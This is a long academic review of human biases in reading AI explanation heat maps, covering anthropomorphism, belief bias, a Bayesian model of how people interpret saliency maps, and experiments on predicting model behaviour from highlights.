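Real maps can be wrong about punctuation. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random sequences of full stops and commas with random labels. There was nothing to learn, and the classifiers did no better than chance, so neither mark should have stood out. Yet when integrated gradients was applied to one of the models, the highest score fell on full stops more often than on commas. The simple gradient strongly favoured the beginning of the sequence. The result shows that a full stop can be highlighted for reasons other than useful information in the text, but not how often this happens in practice, because the texts were artificial and the classifiers had no skill.

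Distrust would have been even more appropriate in the random-score studies. Participants did not know that the colours were random, but they had good reason to wonder after seeing 150 maps in which many commas were red and many adjectives were pale.

One reason to call this a bias is that people use the maps to find out when a model relies on something absurd, such as a name or a punctuation mark. Readers who tone down every absurd highlight will miss these cases, and their expectations will never change, because they discount the evidence that could change them. They are also likely to overestimate how well they know the model. A classifier can learn, for example, that reviews ending in a full stop are more often negative, which few readers would expect.

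A reader who doubts a highlight could also test it instead of just giving it a lower rating. An auditor who distrusts a red full stop can delete it and see whether the output changes. Rating it 3 out of 7 leaves that question open, so even reasonable doubt can do harm if the reader stops there.

The ratings alone can't show how participants arrived at them. One participant might start from the colour and adjust downwards because a full stop seems unlikely to matter. Another might start from their own opinion, adjust upwards because of the colour, and reach the same rating of 3. Kahneman notes that people who correct an intuitive judgement usually correct it too little, so the second participant would stay too close to their own opinion.

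The two explanations differ in how readers respond to the quality of the evidence. Kahneman describes an experiment of this kind about a fictional student, Tom W. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each one, after being told that his description came from personality tests of doubtful validity. People weighing the evidence would have given the description less weight and relied mostly on how many students each field has. Instead, the two groups' average rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98.

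A similar experiment with heat maps could use an artificial model that adds up a fixed weight for each word. The researchers would know exactly how much every word matters, and they could make full stops matter as often as words of praise. One group of readers would see perfectly accurate maps, and another would see maps with a known amount of random error. Both groups would first practise deleting words and watching the output change, to learn how far to trust the colours. They would then rate words' importance to the model, with a bonus for accuracy.

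If readers are reasonably doubtful, sentiment should affect their ratings when the maps are inaccurate and have almost no effect when they are perfect. If readers substitute their own judgement, the U should remain even when the map is perfect and they have had every chance to notice. Two more groups would help to locate the cause. One would rate only how red each word is, to show whether sentiment changes how people see the colour. The other would see the text without colours and rate how important each word is to them. If this second group's ratings predict the errors of the people who saw perfect maps, those people were probably rating how important each word was to them, not to the model.

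## Do readers assume that the model reasons as they do?

Readers who try to judge how important a full stop in a review was to a model can still end up giving their own opinion. If they do not know how the model works, the obvious approach is to imagine how a person would read the review. Their ratings may be exactly the same as those of readers who make an attribute substitution, judging how important the full stop seems to them without noticing that they have changed the question. Learning how the model works should change the first group's ratings but would do little to change the second group's.

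### Thinking about nonhuman minds

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) offer a general psychological theory of anthropomorphism, which they define as the tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to the behaviour of nonhuman agents. They expect more of it when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit, when people want to understand and predict the agent, and when they want company. People who read heat maps want to understand a model, and they usually know much more about people than about models. The desire for company probably matters little to someone who rates words in product reviews. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, anthropomorphism is also more likely when people feel anxious about an agent they can't predict, or when predicting it seems important.

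The knowledge people draw on may be about themselves or about humans in general. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* calls these two kinds egocentric and homocentric, and notes that they are hard to separate. They can lead people to read a map differently. A hotel guest who cares only about quiet rooms might expect a model to react strongly to "noisy", or might expect it to react more to "dirty", thinking that most guests care more about dirt. To find out which kind of knowledge a reader used, a researcher would need to know what that reader thinks, since an average over all readers can't show whether individuals project their own views.

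*Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias* (Dacey, 2017) treats anthropomorphism as a way of forming beliefs, which may be true or false. One of its examples is a 1961 photograph of Ham, a chimpanzee on his way to his space capsule. Ham seems to be grinning with excitement or pride, but in chimpanzees this expression is a "fear grin". He still looks happy to people who know that, because they read the expression as if a human had made it. This mistake does not overestimate Ham's intelligence, since happiness requires no more intelligence than fear.

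Highlights can lead readers to assume that a model understands a word as they do. A person who underlines "amazing" in a review has usually understood it as praise, so when a heat map shows the word in red, the model seems to have understood it the same way. The model may have learned that the word expresses praise, or it may have learned that the word is common in short reviews, which happen to be positive more often. The word is the same colour in either case, so readers can't tell from the highlight whether their assumption is right.

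Dacey doubts that a warning is enough to prevent such errors. His evidence comes from research on racial bias, including an experiment in which participants briefly saw a black or a white face and then identified an object as a tool or a weapon. Telling them to avoid using race led to more errors that fitted the stereotype. In another experiment, bias fell when participants planned to think the word "safe" whenever they saw a black face. Dacey concludes that bringing contrary information to mind helps more than demanding accuracy. Racial stereotypes are a distant comparison, but if the lesson carries over, telling readers that a model isn't human will help less than showing them a model that relies on full stops.

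Readers may also project their own reasoning more strongly onto chatbots than onto the small classifiers in most heat-map studies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how fluent, fitting answers lead people to treat conversational systems much like a friend or a trusted expert. People have less reason to treat a classifier this way if it only outputs "positive" or "negative".

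### Who marked this word, and why?

People are used to seeing text that someone marked for a reason. Students highlight definitions, passages they are likely to forget, things they don't understand and claims they disagree with. Schuff and colleagues point out that readers therefore interpret a highlight using their idea of who made it and why, as well as the words it covers.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this social attribution, a term from psychology for ascribing intentions to others. They contrast it with causal attribution, which traces the events that led to an outcome. "She drank the water because she was thirsty" is a social attribution. People readily make social attributions about things without minds. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants ascribed emotions and intentions to simple moving shapes. If a translation program always gives "doctor" a masculine form, users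 may likewise conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that readers can reasonably interpret highlights in two ways. Readers may take them as a summary, meaning that the model first selected the marked words and then based its decision only on them. Or they may take them as evidence, meaning that the marked words support a decision the model had already made, perhaps partly because of other words.

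Their invented example is a review of a film about the history of Iran, whose writer likes the film but is "disappointed" that it is so short. One component of the model selects words and another classifies them, and the model wrongly labels the review negative. The selecting component has in effect already determined that label because of the word "Iran", but it highlights "disappointed". A reader who takes the highlight as a summary will think that the model gave too much weight to a mild complaint. But replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the prediction, so this reader has mistaken a prejudice for an innocent error.

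To prevent this, Jacovi and Goldberg suggest reversing the order, so that the model classifies the full text first. A second component then looks for a few words that lead to the same decision on their own, and a final check confirms that they do. This guarantees that the highlight is evidence in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, though readers would still be wrong to take it for a summary.

Both readings were meant for highlights that are either on or off, and a heat map with many shades may fit neither. Deletion scores, for example, can understate the combined effect of several words, so they would mislead a reader who takes them as a complete account of the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg base both readings on research about how people explain behaviour, so it is unclear how many readers of heat maps adopt either one.

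### What a colour leaves open

Some of the same researchers later described in more detail what readers have to add (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022). *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* starts from the everyday concepts people use to explain what others do. Its example is a self-driving car. Dirt on the camera makes the car mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign, so it drives too fast, hits a bump that it could not have observed, leaves the road and crashes into a wall.

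The explanation has several parts:

- The sign and the dirt are *representation causes*, things in the world that affected how the car represented its surroundings.
- The *internal representation* is the car's mistaken information that the limit is 50 km/h.
- The bump is an *external cause*. It affected the outcome without affecting how the car represented anything.
- A *contrast case* is an alternative with which people compare the event, such as a drive with a clean camera, in which the accident would not have happened.

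A word heat map gives readers little besides representation causes. Highlighting "Mexican" in the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" does not show whether the model treats the word as a nationality or as a kind of food. One reader may think of "Indian" as the alternative and another may think of "fish", so they will have different expectations about which reviews the model treats alike. A highlighted "she" is just as ambiguous, since a model might use the pronoun as a sign of gender or only to work out which person the sentence is about.

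Jacovi and colleagues argue that people fill such gaps by imagining how they would have represented the situation themselves. Anthropomorphic bias can therefore mislead even a reader who understands every colour correctly. Two people could both rate the importance of "Mexican" as 6 out of 7 and still disagree about what the model will do with the next review. Their ratings would not reveal this disagreement, so the rating studies may miss some of the harm this bias does.

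In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) call the scores "evidence" and the meaning that a person gives them an "interpretation", which they regard as a hypothesis that should be testable. For example, a classifier can tell zebras from salmon by stripes and gills, or by savannas and rivers. Jacovi and colleagues also recommend testing, and count an explanation as successful if the reader's idea of the model still holds after further observations. Someone who thinks that "Mexican" matters as a nationality can replace it with "Indian" and with "fish" and compare the results.

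The folk-concepts account assumes that people see an AI system as an actor with internal representations. Jacovi and colleagues cite some support for this, including a 2021 study in which computer-science students who had taken AI courses attributed humanlike thinking to an AI system, as laypeople did. But they apply the concepts to an imagined reader, and do not measure how often real readers fill the gaps with their own thinking or how often they get it wrong.

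### A formula for projection

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, expressed projection as a formula that predicts how people guess which label an AI system gave an image when they see a map highlighting parts of it. In their theory, readers first expect the AI to choose the label they would choose. They then compare the map with the ones they would have drawn to justify each label, and shift their belief towards labels whose imagined maps are more similar to the one shown.

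Yang and colleagues combine these steps with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence. With x for the image, e for the map and c for a label, the belief after seeing the map is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

P(c | x) is the prior, the reader's belief that the AI chose label c before seeing the map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), expresses how well the map fits that label. The sum below the line runs over all the labels on offer and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood is

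p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

The λ in front appears in every term of Bayes' rule and cancels, which leaves exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]. The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed in 1987 that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar. A larger λ makes the curve steeper, so the map has more influence on the reader. Yang and colleagues estimate only λ from the readers' answers.

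For similarity they use the cosine, with eᵢ for the score of pixel i in the map shown and mᵢ for its score in the map the reader would draw:

similarity = Σ eᵢmᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ mᵢ²)

The result is 1 if both maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. Halving all the scores in a map does not change the result, so a pale map and a strong one with the same pattern count as equal.

Take an invented photograph of a toaster with a quill pen beside it. Before seeing a map, a reader gives a probability of 0.7 to "toaster" and 0.3 to "quill". For simplicity, divide the picture into three equal regions. The map scores the toaster at 0.4, the pen at 0.8 and the background at 0.45. To justify "toaster", the reader would have marked only the toaster, and to justify "quill" only the pen. The similarities are then 0.4 for "toaster" and 0.8 for "quill". With λ = 3, the products of prior and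 likelihood are

toaster: 0.7 × exp(−3 × 0.6) = 0.7 × 0.165 = 0.116

quill: 0.3 × exp(−3 × 0.2) = 0.3 × 0.549 = 0.165

The new probability of "quill" is 0.165 / (0.116 + 0.165), or about 0.59. The reader now thinks the AI probably chose the label that seemed less likely at first.

With two labels, only the difference between the similarities matters. Here it is 0.4, which multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(3 × 0.4), or 3.3. A difference of less than 0.28 would have left "toaster" ahead. The result also depends on λ, as the same map would raise "quill" only to 0.39 with λ = 1, but to 0.96 with λ = 10.

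If the map highlighted only the background, its similarity to both of the reader's own maps would be 0, and the formula would leave the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3. A real reader might take such a map as a sign that something had gone wrong with the AI, but the formula can't account for that.

### The test with 89 images

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They picked 89 images, of which the model had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants guessed which of two labels the model had chosen. One label was always correct. The other was the model's wrong answer if it had made a mistake, and otherwise a label it often confused with the correct one. After exclusions, there were 41 participants who guessed without maps and 46 who guessed with them.

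The group without maps supplied the prior. Two other groups marked the regions that mattered by drawing on blurred versions of the images, one group for the correct label and one for the other label. Their average drawings stood in for the maps that readers would have made themselves.

Participants without maps expected the AI to give the correct label in 73% of trials, although it had been right on only 34% of the images. The maps raised the share of guesses that matched the AI's answer by 14 percentage points on images it had got wrong, but lowered it by about 3 points on images it had got right. The average gain was 8 points overall, but on 33 of the 89 images participants predicted the AI's answer less accurately with the map than without it.

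The formula reproduced this pattern. Across images, its predictions of how often people would guess the AI's answer correlated with how often they did (rank correlation 0.86). Part of this correlation probably comes from the prior, because images on which people guess badly without a map tend to be hard with one too. The full formula predicted answers more accurately than the prior alone (p = 0.006), which is better evidence for the comparison of maps. It also did better than a version that measured similarity pixel by pixel (p = 0.02).

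Confusing maps might also have made people guess at random, but this explanation fits the size of the changes poorly. Random guessing would pull every success rate towards 50%, raising those below it and lowering those above it. If the 73% held for both kinds of image, the maps raised success from 27% to 41% on the AI's mistakes and lowered it from 73% to 70% on the other images. Enough random guessing to cause the rise to 41% would have lowered the 73% to about 59%.

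### Projection or trust?

Yang and colleagues take the 73% as support for projection, because people find these images easy and expected the AI to agree with them. But anyone who believes AI is good at recognising objects would give the same answers, without assuming anything about how it recognises them. People plausibly hold that belief, since *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that they tend to overestimate the performance of AI agents relative to their own.

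Problems that people find hard help more to distinguish between the two explanations. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) used 414 school mathematics problems. An early version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how difficult people found a problem. Participants predicted either ChatGPT's performance (911 people) or that of a randomly chosen person (222 people). Both groups expected more failures on problems that people find harder, though expectations for ChatGPT fell only about half as steeply. General trust in ChatGPT would have raised expectations for every problem, so it does not explain why participants expected more failures on the harder ones.

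This is better evidence of projection than the 73%, but it concerns how well an AI system performs, not which parts of a text it relies on. Dreyfuss and Raux also hesitate to call projection a simple bias, because people with little information about an AI system need some starting assumption.

The drawings in the image experiment have a different problem, because the two groups who made them received different instructions. The group drawing for the correct label had to "enclose" the object, while the group drawing for the other label had to enclose the regions "you believe the robot attended to". So for one label on every image, the drawing that was supposed to show the reader's own reasons showed a guess about a robot's, and the wording had already suggested that the robot pays attention as people do. The two instructions may also have produced drawings of different sizes, which would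 affect the similarities.

Yang and colleagues also excluded people whose drawings differed too much from the group average. This removed 95 of the 160 people who drew for the correct label and 8 of the 80 who drew for the other one. They wanted to exclude inattentive people, but this would also have excluded anyone with an unusual view of the images. They then used the consensus among the remaining people to predict other people's guesses. The formula's success would therefore fit readers who consider what most people would point to at least as well as readers who consider only what they would point to themselves.

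The theory also may not apply to text. The cosine compares maps place by place, so a highlight on "superb" would count as entirely different from an expected highlight on "excellent" in the same sentence. Yang and colleagues suggest using psychological research on similarity to adapt the formula, but leave that to future work. Schuff and colleagues' participants also rated words instead of predicting the model's output, so the formula does not directly predict their ratings.

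Some evidence suggests that people compare text maps with the words they would have marked themselves. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), participants rated maps made by people as higher in quality than maps from integrated gradients, but only when the answer was correct. The researchers attribute this to "explanation confirmation bias", in which people like a map because it matches their own choices. They noticed this bias in themselves when they tried out maps before the study and were disappointed by those that marked other words. However, the ratings don't show that participants believed the model reasons as they do, and the maps made by people may simply have been clearer.

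### When the AI seems more human

If readers project their own thinking because a model seems human, they should do so less when it seems like a machine. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 59 participants an AI that had a name, was described in the active voice, and gave answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For another 58, they called the AI a "black box" and removed all human references. Over 60 rounds, participants chose whether a human or the AI should solve a mathematics problem and saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans did better on a set of problems that people find easy, and the AI did better on a set that people find hard.

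At the end, 34% of participants with the humanlike AI wanted to use it for both the easy and hard sets, compared with 15% of those with the black box (p = 0.016). The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set, which 55% of the humanlike AI group and 73% of the black box group chose. Participants also expected less of the black box in general, which alone could have made them less willing to use it for both sets. But general distrust would not explain why, by the end, participants who thought highly of the black box on easy problems were no more likely to think highly of it on hard ones.

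In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people one of three household robots, from a machine with a gripper to one that looks almost like a woman, and asked what explanations they would expect for the robot's actions. Only the picture varied. Most of the 1,800 answers were anthropomorphic for all three robots, and such answers were more frequent the more human the robot looked. The total is high partly because the researchers defined anthropomorphism broadly. They counted "The fridge was empty", for example, because it implies that the robot can perceive a fridge. The trend across robots is more informative because the definition was the same for all three, though the robots may differ in more than how human they look.

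People also react to how human an AI system's mistakes are. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers from a chatbot that had misunderstood questions about parenting. The answers were all about equally useless, but only some were mistakes that a person might make. The less human mistakes reduced trust more, and 39% of the parents who saw them chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. A full stop highlighted in bright red might have a similar effect, since few people would base their opinion of a hotel on a full stop.

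None of these experiments used heat maps. Together they make it plausible that readers project human reasoning onto a model, and that the way the model is presented affects how much they do so. But they can't show how much this projection affects readers' ratings of coloured words.

### Two biases in one rating

Schuff and colleagues name anthropomorphic bias and belief bias as a single source of error, and their ratings do not separate the two. Readers would give a bright red full stop a lower rating if they assumed that the model ignores punctuation as people do, but also if they were convinced that punctuation is irrelevant to sentiment, whether or not the model is like a person.

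Readers can show belief bias without comparing the model to a human. Someone who thinks that classifiers merely count keywords might rate "great" as important despite its pale highlight, because their belief about how machines work overrides the colour.

The words people use for the model also do not establish whether they assume it reasons as they do. One participant in the English review study gave a lightly coloured surname a 1 and commented, "It probably didn't even notice the last name". The comment describes the model as if it were a person skimming a text, but the low rating matches the pale colour.

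An experiment could separate the biases by giving two groups the same random heat maps and changing only how human the model seems. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) used descriptions that would suit this experiment in a study of trust. Some participants read about an AI called Maya, with a photograph of a real person and the pronoun "she", while others read only about "the AI". If the gap between ratings for words of praise and full stops shrank when the model had no human features, assumptions about a humanlike mind would be part of the cause of that gap. If the gap stayed the same, belief bias or attribute substitution would be a more likely cause.

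Both groups would need the same facts about how the model works, because anyone who learns that a model uses punctuation has good reason to rate full stops higher. The researchers could also ask all participants beforehand how important certain words are to them and how important they think those words are to most people. Where the two answers differ, the researchers could tell from the ratings whether participants had projected onto the model their own view or the view they attribute to most people.

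## Do prior beliefs change what highlights teach people about a model?

A rating of a coloured word has no correct value, so it is hard to say how far a reader's beliefs distorted it. Psychologists have long studied belief bias with logic problems, which do have correct answers. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students short passages on topics such as smoking and police dogs. The students had to assume that everything in a passage was true and decide whether a certain conclusion necessarily followed. One of the arguments, without its surrounding text, was roughly that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive.

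If nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, then some cigarettes are not addictive. This argument is valid, but few people believe its conclusion. The same premises don't show that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everyone believes this and it might seem to follow. The premises would still hold if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments with such problems. This is how often students accepted the conclusion:

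| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions were valid. The instructions for the third experiment stressed twice that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically, and they still accepted two thirds of the invalid but believable ones. Misunderstanding the task is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

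Logic had more influence when the conclusion was hard to believe. Evans and colleagues consider the possibility that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the reasoning only when they disagree. Another possibility is that students felt free to go by their beliefs because the premises do not contradict the invalid conclusions. If the first account also applies to AI explanations, people would look most closely at the ones that surprise them, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports this pattern. A red full stop might then get more attention than a red "amazing", although readers may still dismiss it after examining it closely.

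Time pressure strengthens the bias. People who have only ten seconds for each problem rely more on belief and give fewer correct answers. The usual explanation is that people first answer from belief and can correct that answer by reasoning if they have time. This may be too simple, because Thompson et al. (2018) point to experiments in which people gave logical answers under a very tight deadline. Still, the effect of time pressure matters for studies of heat maps, because crowdworkers earn more per hour if they hurry.

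### A model with a strange rule

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, looked for belief bias in people who predict what a model will do. Their models answered questions by selecting a few words from a Wikipedia passage. Participants saw the same question and passage and guessed which words the model would select. The instructions made clear that they should not try to give the right answer. After each guess, they saw which words the model had selected.

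One model was a version of BERT, an early language model, trained to answer such questions, and it got about 75% of those in the experiment right. The researchers trained another copy of BERT to follow a deliberately odd rule: select the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. For example, one question asks when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded. The correct answer is the 9th century, but the rule gives "recorded". This second model was right about 15% of the time.

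A participant who ignored the highlights and always gave the correct answer would match the good model on about 75% of the questions. A high score on that model is therefore weak evidence that someone has learned anything about it. The same strategy would match the odd model on only 15% of the questions, so to predict it well, a participant has to stop assuming that the model answers sensibly.

The experiment had 123 participants, who each predicted 35 answers. Some saw no highlights. Others saw highlights based on either simple gradients or integrated gradients. The researchers highlighted only the ten highest-scoring tokens for the start of the model's answer and the ten for its end. They treated each person's first 15 predictions as practice, which leaves these results:

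| Highlights | Odd model: matched its answer | Odd model: gave the correct answer | Good model: matched its answer | Good model: gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 48% | 45% | 46% |
| Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% | 84% | 88% |
| Gradients | 69% | 6% | 79% | 81% |

Without highlights, participants gave the correct answer three times as often as the odd model's answer, even though they had seen at least 15 of its strange choices. With either kind of highlight, they gave the model's answer more than half the time. Highlights can evidently help people give up a wrong belief about a model, at least when they also see its answers.

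Belief bias explains only part of the poor results without highlights. At least 36% of the guesses about the odd model matched neither its answer nor the correct one. With the good model, participants gave the correct answer only 46% of the time, though always giving it would have scored about 75%. González and colleagues suggest that participants had noticed the model's occasional mistakes and came to expect more, without knowing when they would occur. They also think some participants may have lacked the motivation to look for a pattern. Highlights could have raised the scores by keeping people engaged as well as by correcting their beliefs.

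### Learning the rule or copying the highlight

Participants could still see the highlights while they made their predictions. If the model's answer was one of the highlighted words, they could have picked it without learning how the model works. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had avoided this problem by showing explanations during training but not during the test. González and colleagues object that people would need far more examples to learn a model's behaviour this way, and would fall back on their beliefs in the meantime.

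The early predictions offer a clue. González and colleagues published averages for all 35 predictions and for the last 20, from which one can calculate the first 15, assuming that every participant completed the series. For the odd model, the results are roughly as follows:

| Highlights | First 15: matched the model | First 15: gave the correct answer | Last 20: matched the model | Last 20: gave the correct answer |
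|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 57% | 16% | 48% |
| Integrated gradients | 2% | 52% | 58% | 22% |
| Gradients | 57% | 13% | 69% | 6% |

At first, people who saw highlights from integrated gradients answered the questions themselves and almost never matched the model, much like people who saw no highlights. Later they matched it more than half the time. They had seen highlights from the start, so simple copying can't explain the change. They seem to have learned how to use the highlights by comparing them with the model's answers. Seeing the answers without highlights helped much less.

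With simple gradients, participants matched the odd model more than half the time from the start. These highlights probably made its answer easy to spot, so it is more plausible that participants simply copied the answer. Even the people who improved may have learned where in a map to look for the answer, rather than that the model always picks the question's last word. To find out, the researchers could have removed the highlights for a few final questions or asked participants to describe the rule.

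People do not always learn a model's behaviour from explanations, even when they can experiment. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts during training and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. Afterwards they predicted its output on new texts only slightly better than chance, and access to explanations did not help. This was true even for a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word.

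### A ranking that depends on the model

Integrated gradients did better than simple gradients on the good model (84% to 79%) but worse on the odd model (58% to 69%), and the difference on the odd model was statistically significant. A researcher who had tested only the good model might have recommended integrated gradients to everyone. González and colleagues conclude that studies should not rely on good models alone, because participants can then succeed by expecting the model to agree with them.

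However, the ranking reverses only without the practice trials. Over all 35 predictions, simple gradients were ahead of integrated gradients on both models, by 82% to 71% on the good one and by 64% to 34% on the odd one. The 84% therefore reflects practice as well as the quality of the highlights. Still, the gap between the methods was almost three times as large on the odd model, so a test with only the good model would have made integrated gradients look much less confusing than they were.

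The researchers also tried a milder way to make the model's answers differ from the reader's, using passages with distractor sentences, which mislead models but rarely people. For the question about "Norman", such a sentence might give the century in which someone first recorded the Latin word for "Saxon". These sentences lowered the good model's F1 score, which measures how much its answers overlap with the correct ones, from 0.79 to 0.66.

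On these passages, participants with simple gradients gave the correct answer 60% of the time and the model's answer 49% of the time. With integrated gradients, the figures were 35% and 52%. So the two groups predicted the model about equally well, but the simple gradients group stayed closer to what they would have answered themselves. Recording only successful predictions would have hidden this difference.

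### Choosing between two models

In a second experiment, González and colleagues showed 48 people highlights from two models side by side and asked which model would probably perform better on new questions. When the choice was between the good model and the odd one, participants chose correctly 89% of the time with simple gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, a difference that was not significant.

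The researchers then replaced the odd model with a smaller version of BERT, which was also meant to answer the questions properly but scored about 20 F1 points below the good model. Participants still chose correctly 85% of the time with simple gradients, but only 52% of the time with integrated gradients, which is close to chance. About half of their comments in the integrated gradients condition complained of irrelevant highlights, compared with about 15% for simple gradients.

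Participants' comments suggest that they still relied on their beliefs in the harder comparison, whereas González and colleagues think that they no longer could and so had to reason more analytically. One participant noted that the answer had to be a year and that the model had not highlighted any, and another thought that the answer should be a name. These people were comparing the highlights with the words they considered relevant, much as Yang and colleagues' theory of image maps would predict.

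This is also a sensible way to choose, since a model that uses the right words will often be the better one. Participants' beliefs apparently led them to the right choice with simple gradients, but gave little guidance with integrated gradients. Beliefs could still affect their choices in this harder comparison.

The 52% also doesn't show that integrated gradients described the models less accurately, because words that look irrelevant to a reader may have influenced the model. González and colleagues leave open whether the method is more faithful, and whether engineers who know how such models work could make better use of it.

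### When a surprising word is a good clue

Some highlights contradict readers' beliefs because the beliefs are wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained classifiers on Amazon reviews and found that "problems" was a sign of a positive review. In reviews of car products, "fit" was a sign of a negative one. People expect a car part to fit, so they tend to mention it only when it doesn't. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, found that "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review of a Chicago hotel, perhaps because people who invent reviews like to give the hotel's full name.

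A reader who sees "fit" highlighted in a negative review may conclude that the model has made a mistake. In the Amazon study, 300 participants used different combinations of tools to work out how a classifier used such words. With just a pie chart of how often a word appeared in positive and negative reviews, they could name the right sentiment, but they did not find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. They did best when they also saw example reviews or common phrases. Phrases such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes", for instance, make it easier to see why "minutes" can be a clue to both sentiments.

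A heat map gives less information than the pie chart, since a single-colour map doesn't show which sentiment a word supports. Readers may therefore need other evidence before they accept a surprising highlight, because they can't tell from the map alone whether it marks a useful clue or an error in the model or the scores.

### Taking belief out of the test

González and colleagues recommend weak models, distractor sentences and closer comparisons. They also recommend clear instructions, because people interpret vague ones according to their existing beliefs, and suggest leaving out questions with several possible answers. Researchers could reduce time pressure by paying for accuracy as well as for finished tasks, since crowdworkers hurry even when the time limit is generous.

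Researchers can also limit the influence of prior beliefs by inventing a domain. Some earlier studies asked people to imagine recommending recipes or medicines to aliens, whose needs nobody has beliefs about. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly used meaningless artificial curves in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Each curve contained a peak or a valley that determined its category, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. Highlights marked where to look but did not show the curve's category. After 20 practice trials with feedback, 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify 20 more curves.

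Guessing would give an average of 50%, and knowledge of the subject could not help anyone do better. Participants averaged 69% with perfectly placed highlights and 54% when only 70% of the highlighted area overlapped with the right region. Some people who saw perfect highlights did very well, while others scored close to chance. Only 14 of the 51 people in that group could describe the pattern that separated the categories.

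In this task, accurate highlights alone taught many people very little. Researchers could easily miss this failure in a study with familiar texts and a good model, because participants would make up for it with their own knowledge. But meaningless curves are also harder to interpret than sentences, and people who use heat maps at work do have beliefs about language. Researchers can use an invented domain to see how much the highlights contribute by themselves, but they still need familiar texts to find out how readers combine highlights with what they already believe.

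### Newer models and open questions

There seems to be no direct replication of the experiment with current language models, but some newer studies show that people still expect AI systems to answer as they themselves would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), people made economic choices, for example about risk, and then predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose for a human user. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose.

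The problems had no single correct answer, so participants' own choices differed. This allowed the researchers to separate two kinds of projection, which González and colleagues could not do, because almost everyone would consider the same words in a passage to be the right answer. Their formula is

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

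Here ρ measures how strongly people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how well they anticipate the AI's departure from the human average. Suppose a person would invest $80, people on average would invest $60, and the AI would invest $30. With ρ = 0 and r = 1, that person would correctly predict $30. With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.2, they would predict $40 + $30 − $6 = $64.

He and colleagues found both kinds of projection. People's predictions correlated strongly with their own choices, and those with more experience of AI were no more accurate. These results resemble those from the question-answering experiment when people saw no highlights. But no one in this study saw an explanation, so it can't show whether highlights would have helped.

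Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested written explanations that GPT-4 gave for its own answers. They asked 28 people to predict the model's answers to follow-up questions rather than give their own. With the explanations, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations can evidently make people feel they understand a model without making them much better at predicting its answers.

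The large gains in González and colleagues' experiment may not carry over to today's large language models, which write new text and have no single rule that a reader could learn from 15 examples. The odd model in the experiment followed one simple rule, and its answer was always a word in the passage that could be highlighted.

The researchers also designed the odd model so that people's prior beliefs about it would be wrong, so results from it can't show how often such beliefs mislead people in ordinary use. An earlier study of question answering, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), attributed only about 3–5% of users' errors to belief bias. But it separately counted the many cases where users accepted a wrong answer because it sounded plausible, and a broader definition of belief bias might include some of these.

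Predicting a model's answer also differs from rating how important a word was to it. A participant could correctly predict that the odd model will choose "recorded" and still rate the word low because it seems unimportant. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the shift in the ratings in Schuff and colleagues' study came from belief.

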